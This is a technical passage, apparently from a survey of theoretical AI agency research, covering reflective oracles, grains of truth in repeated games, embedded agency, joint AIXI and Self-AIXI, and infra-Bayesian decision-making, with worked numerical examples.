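Nachbar's result is about what the players believe possible, whereas *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) makes no assumption about priors. Its players need not be Bayesian. The paper starts with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's. The players are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and base their forecasts only on the actions they have observed.

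If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The mean squared error of that player's forecasts does not go to zero, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

As before, both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. If they care only about the next round, a rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If matching on heads is worth 1.003 to the matcher and matching on tails 0.998, its expected payoffs are equal only when it forecasts heads with probability 0.998/2.001, or about 0.49875. With any other forecast, however close, the matcher prefers one face and shows it for certain. There are countably many possible histories, so a player can make only countably many forecasts, while the payoffs are drawn from a continuum. The probability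 that any of these forecasts produces an exact tie is therefore zero.

The full proof needs more steps because patient players could in principle coordinate through long deterministic patterns. If both players forecast accurately, each expects almost no net gain, since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss and each can nearly break even by flipping a coin. If either player were almost certain to take some action, the other could exploit it for a larger gain. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. Foster and Young show that this again requires an exact tie, which occurs with probability zero.

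Kalai and Lehrer's theorem remains true, but in these games its main assumption fails for almost all payoffs. An outside observer might not notice the failure, because the long-run frequencies can still match an equilibrium, as they do in fictitious play.

### Why AIXI's class omits AIXI

Nachbar traces his argument to a point the statistician Philip Dawid made in 1985. If a Bayesian considers a set of processes that is closed under simple changes, the Bayesian's prediction method is, loosely speaking, more complicated than any process in the set.

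AIXI is an extreme case, because it is incomputable while all its hypotheses are computable. If two AIXI agents played matching pennies, each agent's hypotheses would include every opponent that a program could implement, but not its actual opponent. The convergence theorems for AIXI would therefore not apply to either agent.

More modest agents have the same problem. An agent that considers every program able to choose a move within one second needs much longer than a second to run them all, so a copy of the agent is not among its hypotheses. Two programs also can't solve this problem by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

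### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle avoids this regress by answering questions about programs without running them. These programs output 0 or 1, may flip coins, and may consult the oracle themselves. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015, and Kim and Lee later used it for AIQI.

A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. As Leike and colleagues define it, the oracle must answer as follows:

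1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.
3. Otherwise the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The third case arises only when p is exactly the probability of a 1 if the program always halts, but it can arise for a range of p if the program sometimes runs forever. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, and can give either answer in between.

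The obvious threat to the oracle's consistency is a program that queries the oracle about the program's own output and does the opposite. Suppose the query is "Do I output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?", and the program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would be false because the program would always output 0, and a definite no would be false because it would always output 1. Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2, and the oracle should always have answered yes. If q is above 1/2, it should always have answered no. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle may randomise.

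Using a different threshold does not let the program contradict the oracle. If the threshold is 0.4, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.6, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.4.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that oracles satisfying all these conditions exist, but their proof did not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches one. At stage k, it writes a table of answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 2^(−k), and checks the table for contradictions by running each program for k steps. It then looks for a finer table that extends the current one, and goes back to an earlier stage if there is none. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm revises its choice at each stage only finitely often, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

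### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues build their class by fixing one reflective oracle and listing all the programs that may consult it. Each program defines an environment by giving probabilities for the next percept. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability, so every program yields a proper environment. The class therefore contains every computable environment and many others. Like AIXI, the agent gives each environment a positive weight and forms the mixture.

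Here a program with access to the oracle can compute the mixture's predictions, so the mixture is itself in the class of hypotheses, unlike AIXI's mixture, which is outside its class.

The agent also has to choose an action. With the oracle's help, a program can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision, but approximations never reveal whether two values are exactly equal. Leike and colleagues solve this with another question to the oracle. For actions a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, they construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

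½ (1 + V(a) − V(b)),

and the agent asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If a is better, the answer must be yes, and the agent takes a. If b is better, the answer must be no, and it takes b. If they are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and either action is optimal.

The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore also a program with access to the oracle. This policy and the rules of a computable game together form an environment on the list. So a Bayesian agent with this class gives positive weight to an environment that contains another Bayesian agent of the same kind.

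In a single round of matching pennies, the construction produces the equilibrium by itself when both players choose in this way and each knows the other's program. If the oracle's answers made the matcher show heads more than half the time, the mismatcher would strictly prefer tails. The matcher would then also strictly prefer tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out the matcher showing tails more than half the time, so the oracle's answers must make both players show each face with probability 1/2.

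*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a class escapes the impossibility theorems. The class violates Nachbar's diversity condition because it contains strategies that randomise but not the deterministic variants the condition requires. One such randomising strategy uses the oracle in round t to predict the move of the t-th program on the list, and makes the other move. Any deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in at least one round it makes a move that the randomising strategy would never make.

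Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs, but it might not cover any computable ones, since these are countable and so have probability zero under a continuous distribution. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs through the probabilities it assigns to programs that do not halt. It can therefore make the values of two actions exactly equal, creating the ties that Foster and Young rule out.

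A Bayesian player in this class could still break every tie by a fixed rule without losing anything by its own calculation. But its strategy might then fall outside the class, in which case the other player's prior would no longer contain a grain of truth.

### Convergence when the game is known, and when it is not

When the players know the game, the class meets the requirements of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable repeated game, Bayesian players who predict each other with a suitable mixture over the class will, with probability one, eventually play almost like an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to randomise almost evenly. Leike and colleagues had already stated a similar result, but they did not construct the class of strategies it requires. They also believed that each player must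 know that the others are Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues show is unnecessary.

When the players must also learn the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough for Bayes-optimal players. In an example from Leike and colleagues, neither player knows that the game is matching pennies, or even that there is another player. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three and the mismatcher wins the other. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But both have dogmatic priors, under which any departure from their current behaviour would probably end all reward, so neither ever tries anything else.

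Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 as the game continues. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat the same situation, and the players need not know at the start that anyone else exists. Thompson sampling is a program with access to the oracle, so each player's true environment, which includes the other samplers, is in its class. The theorem on a single Thompson sampler therefore applies to each player.

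The equilibrium is weaker than the one informed players could reach. The strategies become good replies in the situations that arise, but the players may never learn how the others would behave in other situations. Like the result for a single Thompson sampler, the theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not account for rewards that exploration has already destroyed.

Wyeth and colleagues rebuild the construction, which had allowed only two actions, for games with any finite number of actions and observations. They also find that a Thompson sampler's prior weights must sum to exactly one, since otherwise the draw of a hypothesis may never finish. For Bayes-optimal players, the weights can sum to less than one because the oracle can complete the mixture.

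### The cost in computation and in common knowledge

No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. The oracle that Leike and colleagues construct is limit-computable, meaning that a program's answers can converge to the right ones, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. The strategies that use this oracle are limit-computable too. Both are much closer to computable than the existence proof suggested, but the convergence theorems don't cover players who stop the calculation after a fixed time.

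The players must also all use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they may differ wherever the rules don't determine the oracle's answer. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution, even an incomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable. A player with a different oracle could therefore follow a strategy outside the first player's class, and the grain of truth condition would then fail.

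A shared oracle thus partly coordinates the players before they start. Nachbar had concluded that learnable and consistent beliefs must build in some equilibrium assumption, and the shared oracle seems to be such an assumption. It is weaker than assuming the equilibrium itself, because the players still begin very uncertain about each other's strategies and have to learn them. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

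## An agent that is part of the environment it models

In every model so far, the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and, in their idealised version, can keep every possible game in mind. A robot in the real world, however, is made of the same matter as its surroundings, which can damage or change it, and its own computations are among the events it has to predict. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like this robot embedded, and agents like AIXI and the idealised player dualistic.

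### Why the true world does not fit inside the agent

An embedded agent is smaller than its world because it is only one part of it. Suppose a toy world has 1,000 bits of state, 100 of which make up the agent. An exact record of the world at one moment takes 1,000 bits, so the agent cannot store one, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states to consider. The record would also have to include the agent itself, and a copy of the agent's 100 bits would use all of its storage.

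Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent cannot hold even one exact, detailed hypothesis about its world. It therefore cannot achieve realizability in the usual way, by enlarging the hypothesis class until it surely contains the truth. AIXI can do this because it is incomputable and so, in effect, much larger than its world. If an embedded agent's hypotheses are detailed models that fit in its memory, the true world is not among them, and no theorem that requires w(μ) > 0 applies.

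Demski and Garrabrant agree that a theory need not describe a program anyone could run, but they argue that AIXI leaves out problems that approximating it would not solve. A better approximation to Bayesian updating over all possible worlds would not show an agent how to reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

### A short description of a large world

The size argument is based on the number of bits in a state, but a hypothesis can be much shorter than the states it describes. If a 50-bit program generates the whole toy world, it fits in the agent's 100 bits. Demski and Garrabrant themselves acknowledge that an agent smaller than its world might know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions. The true world could then be in the agent's hypothesis class.

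But the agent also has to compute the program's predictions, because Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's weight using the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest percept. Running the 50-bit program step by step means writing down states of 1,000 bits, which the agent has no room for. The simulated world also contains the agent, which is running the simulation, so an exact simulation would have to contain itself. An agent can therefore state the true hypothesis without being able to work out what it predicts.

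The standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that a Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, which is called logical omniscience. Uncertainty about those consequences is called logical uncertainty. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but nobody has run one far enough to know the digit at position 10³⁰. A sensible probability that this digit is a 7 is 1/10, even though the program determines the answer.

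Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent cannot handle such questions in the usual way, with a prior over mathematical statements that it updates on whatever it proves. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis. As the agent proves more statements, its probabilities keep swinging instead of settling, much like those of the coin predictor whose two hypotheses were both wrong.

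Logical induction, which Garrabrant and other researchers proposed in 2016, relaxes the requirement of consistency. The traditional argument for Bayesian probabilities is that they protect an agent from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. But if an agent does not know all the consequences of its beliefs, someone who has proved more can offer it bets that are certain to lose. Demski and Garrabrant say that one idea behind logical induction is to require protection only against bets based on consequences that are quick to compute. This gives a standard for good probabilities about results the agent has not yet worked out. They consider logical induction an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff's method that also covers mathematical uncertainty.

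### Joint AIXI: one distribution over actions and percepts

Most attempts to embed AIXI set aside limits on computation and address the other difficulty, that the agent is part of the world it predicts. The most direct approach is to let AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

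Joint AIXI's belief is Solomonoff's mixture over the whole history of actions and percepts, treated as the output of a single program. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on having taken it and plans with the resulting probabilities of percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts, so each action shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it higher probability, whereas in AIXI only percepts change the weights.

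This can draw weight away from the best model of the environment. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, the environment returns the same number as the percept, and the agent considers two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent chooses 1 | Chance that the percept copies the action |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.5 | 1 |
| Habit | 1 | 0.6 |

If the agent in fact always chooses 1, each step has probability 0.5 under the copying hypothesis and 0.6 under the habit hypothesis. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the habit hypothesis grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and reach about 9,000 to 1 after 50 steps. The agent then gives the next percept only a 60 percent chance of being a copy, although every percept so far has been one. If it had updated only on percepts, it would have settled on the copying hypothesis. That hypothesis describes the environment exactly, but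 neither hypothesis describes the environment and the agent together.

Solomonoff's class contains "always choose 1, and copy", along with every other computable rule for actions combined with copying. Joint AIXI's setting is realizable if programs in the class can generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. But joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising over incomputable beliefs, which no program in the class can do. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the setting as unrealizable, however simple the environment is.

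Wyeth and Hutter see little hope of a useful guarantee about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. Using an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they show that some infinite sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI's beliefs from learning even the copying environment. On that sequence, the probability of the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so the total probability that the beliefs give to the percepts falls to zero. In contrast, AIXI's mixture keeps this total probability above a positive constant for every sequence of actions, because its class contains the copying environment.

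If the agent rescales Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol so that they sum to one, it learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops. Its probability for the correct percept goes to 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with random percepts, but the question is open.

They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the misleading actions itself, so it may still behave well in practice. Another of their mixtures keeps the joint hypotheses but updates the weights only on percepts. This mixture dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, so it would learn the copying environment whatever the agent did.

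### Self-AIXI: uncertainty about one's own policy

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), use two separate beliefs. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over the policies it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h), where the sum runs over all policies π in a class P.

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. The agent updates these weights using its own actions, and updates the weights of environments using percepts.

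AIXI plans on the assumption that it will always choose the best action. Self-AIXI instead picks the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as ζ predicts. This choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and the agent gradually learns to predict its own improvements. The game-playing program MuZero uses a similar method, searching some moves ahead and training a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects. When Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments, Self-AIXI's did better in three and equally well in two.

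Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value, as calculated with ξ, converges on average to AIXI's in every environment in the class. One of the proof's two conditions is a grain of truth about the agent itself: the policy class must contain the policy that Self-AIXI follows, or the agent's forecasts of its own actions may not converge. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class. As with AIQI, adding what is missing may not work, because the addition can change how the agent acts.

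Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle. They take the class of all policies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out. This class contains a mixture that dominates every policy in it and a Self-AIXI policy that uses this mixture. They also point out that one formula in the 2023 definition mistakenly fails to update the agent's beliefs on the action it is considering.

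The other condition concerns actions the agent does not take. Let the gap be the best achievable value minus the value of behaving as ζ predicts. From some time on, the average gap after the worst next action must be at most 1 + α times the average gap after the agent's own next action, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds except in some exotic classes.

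The condition can fail even if the agent knows its environment. Suppose the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or enter a corridor, which gives no reward on that step. From the corridor it can go on to a reward of 1 per step forever, or turn back, which also gives no reward on that step. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 0.5, while entering the corridor and going on is worth 0.9.

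The agent considers two policies it might be following. The steady policy always stays, but would go on if it were in the corridor. The wavering policy enters the corridor about once in a thousand steps and then always turns back. Since only the wavering policy ever enters, the agent reasons that if it entered, it would turn back. This makes entering worth only about 0.41, so the agent stays at every step.

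If the agent were in the corridor, it would go on, because that is clearly the better choice from there, so it is following the steady policy. The true hypothesis about the agent is in its class and gains weight at every step, yet the agent never gets the better reward. Its gap is about 0.40 after staying and 0.55 after entering, a ratio of nearly 1.4, which is above the limit of 1/γ, or about 1.11. An agent that planned two steps ahead would solve this problem, but it would fail in the same way if the corridor were one step longer.

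Alexander Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture for Solomonoff's prior in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They show that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal computer and a computable environment for which the agent fails to converge to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the true environment. Their construction adapts the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. The problem disappears if the number of planning steps grows without limit over time.

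### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent unknowns. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption too. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent forms a mixture ρ over these universes and, like joint AIXI, updates it on both actions and percepts.

Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes the other player's choice is independent of its own, it defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other player does. But if it believes the two choices match with probability m, it expects an average of 2m from cooperating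 and 3 − 2m from defecting, so it cooperates when m is above 3/4. Against an exact copy of itself, m is 1, so both players cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1.

Causal decision theory recommends that an agent defect even against a copy of itself, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe. An embedded agent's choice is an event in the universe, and the agent predicts less accurately if it ignores the evidence its choice provides.

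Expecting similarity can also speed up learning. Suppose an agent believes that it and another player each run one of 1,024 programs. If it considers all pairs equally likely, each pair has a weight of about one in a million, and the bound on the total prediction loss is 13.9 nats. If it instead gives half its weight to both running the same program, the bound falls to 7.6 nats when they do and rises only to 14.6 when they do not. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior which links the agent to its environment never predicts worse, on average over that prior, than the same prior with the links removed. They also prove that Solomonoff's prior always contains such links. Intuitively, a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one that uses two unrelated programs.

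The setting is realizable in their sense if ρ dominates the true universe. Then, with probability one, the agent's forecasts of both its percepts and its own actions merge with the truth.

The agent must also give every possible history a positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the reason with an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, it cannot use conditional probabilities to calculate what would happen if it took the ten, because it would have to divide zero by zero.

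Dominance is hard to achieve because the true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on ρ. Meulemans and colleagues construct two classes that achieve it. One uses a reflective oracle and includes agents that plan over an unlimited future. The other uses a new kind of oracle that answers questions about ρ, such as whether the next bit is a 1 with probability greater than p. The programs in the mixture may consult this oracle, so the oracle and the mixture depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent pair exists.

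With the new oracle, programs that never halt add nothing to the predictions, just as in Solomonoff's mixture, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their missing probability arbitrarily. But the new oracle requires all agents to share one prior. It also limits the number of oracle queries a program can make for each bit of output, so agents can only approximate an unlimited planning horizon, by looking further ahead over time.

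Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of either kind that share a world converge to a subjective form of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs and those beliefs closely match what it experiences. The policy can still be bad, because for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs under which an embedded agent considers that policy its best response. Such an agent may treat a departure from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never depart.

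### A truth that depends on the prior

For a dualistic agent, the true environment μ is the same whatever the agent believes. The true universe combines μ with the agent's actual policy, which depends on the agent's prior and planning method. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing either can change the true universe.

The earlier agent with the buttons, for example, gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that pressing another button would end all reward. This keeps it at a reward of 0.01 forever, even if every other button really gives 1. If a designer lowers the weight to 0.9, another button appears to be worth 0.1, and the agent presses it. The machine has not changed, but in the true universe the agent now gets 1 at every step.

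Realizability for an embedded agent is thus a joint condition on its prior and its planning method. An analyst must first work out how an agent with that prior and planning method would behave, then check whether the prior covers the resulting universe. With a dualistic agent, the analyst can fix μ at the start and check whether the prior gives it positive weight.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of problem to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to contradict it. No definite map can be accurate, and for the same reason reflective oracles sometimes have to answer at random.

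The environment can still be separated from the agent in a limited sense, by defining it as the rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. But if the world contains a copy of the agent, even this rule may depend on the agent's prior. For example, giving the agent and its copy a new prior also changes the opponent that each one faces.

Comparisons between agents need care for the same reason. The loss bounds of 7.6 and 13.9 nats apply to two priors in the same universe, but agents with different priors may act differently and so produce different universes. Meulemans and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the environment and measuring each agent's loss in the universe its own behaviour produces.

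In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model with no boundary between agent and environment. The agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring still judge the agent from the position of a very intelligent designer outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

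Reflective oracles allow an agent to hold consistent beliefs about a world that contains it, but the size argument still applies. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents based on these oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. An agent with limited memory still cannot describe its whole world in detail, so some theorists have turned to beliefs that leave part of the world undescribed.

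## Replacing single hypotheses with sets of distributions

An agent too small to describe its whole world can still describe parts of it correctly. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, uses such partial descriptions as hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set.

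### Hypotheses about part of the world

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of the hypothesis that every second bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0 with probability one. The odd-numbered bits may follow any pattern, even an incomputable one.

A single distribution can't leave the odd-numbered bits open in this way. It has to assign them probabilities, and if it predicts them badly, it can lose weight to another distribution that predicts those bits better but the even-numbered ones worse. Joint AIXI's beliefs could likewise shift from the copying hypothesis to the habit hypothesis.

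A much larger class of hypotheses can avoid this particular failure. The 2023 essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that Solomonoff's predictor with rescaled probabilities learns that the even-numbered bits are 0, whatever the odd-numbered bits are.

A credal set is a set of distributions that is closed, meaning it contains its own limits, and convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Requiring convexity does not change the worst case, because the expected reward under an average of two distributions is never below the lower of their two expected rewards.

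For an agent that acts, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call an environment consistent with M if, after every history and for every action a, its distribution over observations lies in M(a). This distribution may differ each time the agent takes action a, and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

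The true environment therefore only has to satisfy some hypothesis in the class, not equal one. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "every second bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0".

This requirement is much weaker than ordinary realizability, but it can still fail. If an even-numbered bit is ever 1, the hypothesis that they are all 0 is false. A designer can widen the set, for example to all distributions that give each even-numbered bit at least a 99 percent chance of being 0. The widest hypothesis, that anything can happen, is true of every environment, but it gives the agent no guarantee better than the worst possible outcome.

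### Choosing by the worst case

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the decision rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People usually value bets on drawing red and on drawing black from the same urn equally, but they value both bets less for the second urn.

No single probability explains this. If each bet pays $100, a Bayesian who values money linearly must assign the two bets on an urn values that add up to $100. Suppose instead that the agent considers every probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 possible for the second urn, and values each bet by its worst case. The lowest probability of winning is 0.4 for either color, so each bet is worth $40. For the first urn the set contains only 0.5, so each bet is worth $50.

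An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a prior over several credal sets. It then values a policy π at

Σ w(H) · min V(π, ν), where the sum runs over the hypotheses H and each minimum over the distributions ν in H.

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian planning.

### A bet against a predictor

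The difference between averaging and taking the worst case matters most when something in the environment predicts what the agent will do. Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor chooses which question to ask the agent. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet pays 1.1 and a wrong one costs 1.

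A Bayesian who considers both answers equally likely expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and bets. But suppose the predictor knows both answers and knows how the Bayesian would bet on each question. It asks a question the Bayesian would get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so the average payoff is

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

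The worst-case agent's credal set contains every distribution in which the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, with no restriction on how the choice of question depends on them. If the agent plans to bet yes on both questions, the plan's worst-case value is −0.475, because under one distribution in the set the predictor always asks a question whose answer is no if there is one. Betting on only one question has a worst-case value of −0.5, because the predictor may ask that question when the bet would lose and the other when it would win. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so the agent declines.

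Several features of the game are needed for this result.

If the predictor exploits the Bayesian agent in a fraction q of rounds and otherwise picks a question at random, the agent's average payoff is 0.05 − 0.525q, which is negative only if q is above about 9.5 percent. Against a predictor that always picks at random, the worst-case agent gives up an average of 0.05 per round and gains nothing in return. The payoffs also matter, since a bet that paid more than 3 when correct would be worth making even in the worst case.

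The predictor must also foresee the actual bet. An agent that hears the question and then flips a secret coin to choose yes or no is right half the time, whichever question the predictor asks. It gains 0.05 per round on average, so the worst-case agent would also bet. Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, rule this out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) by using deterministic policies. They object that randomised policies assume a source of random bits that the rest of the world can never read.

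Adding hypotheses to the prior may or may not protect the Bayesian from the predictor. It does not if the answer is independent of the bet under every hypothesis. However many such hypotheses the Bayesian mixes, after hearing a question it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to either yes or no, so it expects to gain at least 0.05 from the better bet. It therefore always bets, and the predictor always exploits it.

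The Bayesian does stop losing if it gives some weight to the hypothesis that every bet wins with probability 1/4, whichever side it takes. This hypothesis falsely implies that betting changes the answer, but it gives the right odds for any deterministic policy that bets on both questions. If it starts with a weight of 1/1000 against the fair-game hypothesis, a Bayesian that cares only about the current round stops betting after fewer than 40 rounds on average, having lost about 18. So a Bayesian that rules out any link between bet and outcome fails in this example, but not every Bayesian does.

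The worst-case agent needs no such false hypothesis. Under each member of its credal set, the answers and the choice of question are independent of the bet. They become linked to the bet because the agent fixes a policy before taking the minimum over the set, so the worst member can differ from policy to policy.

Kosoy and Appel follow the same steps for Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1. A reliable predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent's hypothesis allows either prediction but adds that a wrong prediction leads to infinite reward. The worst case then never includes a wrong prediction, so taking only the opaque box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. The added rule fits the data because the agent never sees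 this predictor fail. As Kosoy told AXRP, the method breaks down if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that then has probability zero, because no observation could show such a prediction to be wrong.

### Why conditioning each distribution is not enough

A Bayesian who plans in advance takes the same actions as one who decides step by step with updated beliefs. With credal sets, the two methods can lead to different actions if the agent updates in the obvious way, by conditioning every distribution in the set on what it has seen.

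Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an agent whose hypothesis is a set of two environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails is best in COPY and harmless in REVERSE HEADS, so every good plan includes it. Suppose the coin lands heads. The table gives the reward from that point on and the value of the whole plan, which also counts the half of cases in which the coin lands tails.

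| Answer after heads | Reward now, COPY | Reward now, REVERSE HEADS | Whole plan, COPY | Whole plan, REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |

In advance, the agent prefers to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.25. If it conditions both environments on heads and considers only future reward, the worst case is 0 for either answer, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

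If the agent can randomise, conditioning makes it strictly worse off. Under the best plan, the agent says "heads" after heads with probability 1/4, and the plan is worth 0.625 in both environments. After conditioning, the agent would choose probability 1/2, and the worst-case value of its whole policy would drop to 0.5.

A Bayesian can ignore the branches that did not happen because, under a single distribution, their value adds the same constant to every option. In a credal set, this constant differs between distributions (0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS), which affects which distribution is the worst.

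Infra-Bayesian updating therefore stores two extra numbers with each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. The triple assigns to a reward function f the value

λ · E[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ.

When the agent observes an event, it makes two changes to every member. It keeps only the part of λμ in which the event happens, which multiplies the scale λ by the event's probability under μ. It also adds to the offset b the expected reward from the branches that the event ruled out, given how the agent would have acted in them.

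After heads, COPY has scale 0.5 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has scale 0.5 and offset 0.25. Finally, the agent rescales the set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. Here it subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides the result by 0.5. In the worst case, saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0, so the agent says "tails", as it had planned.

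Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, note that this rule reduces to Bayes' rule if the set has one member, and that it never creates new corners of the set, so a program needs to store only the corners. To stay consistent, the agent has to remember what it would have done, and earned, in situations that never arose.

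### What the agent can count on

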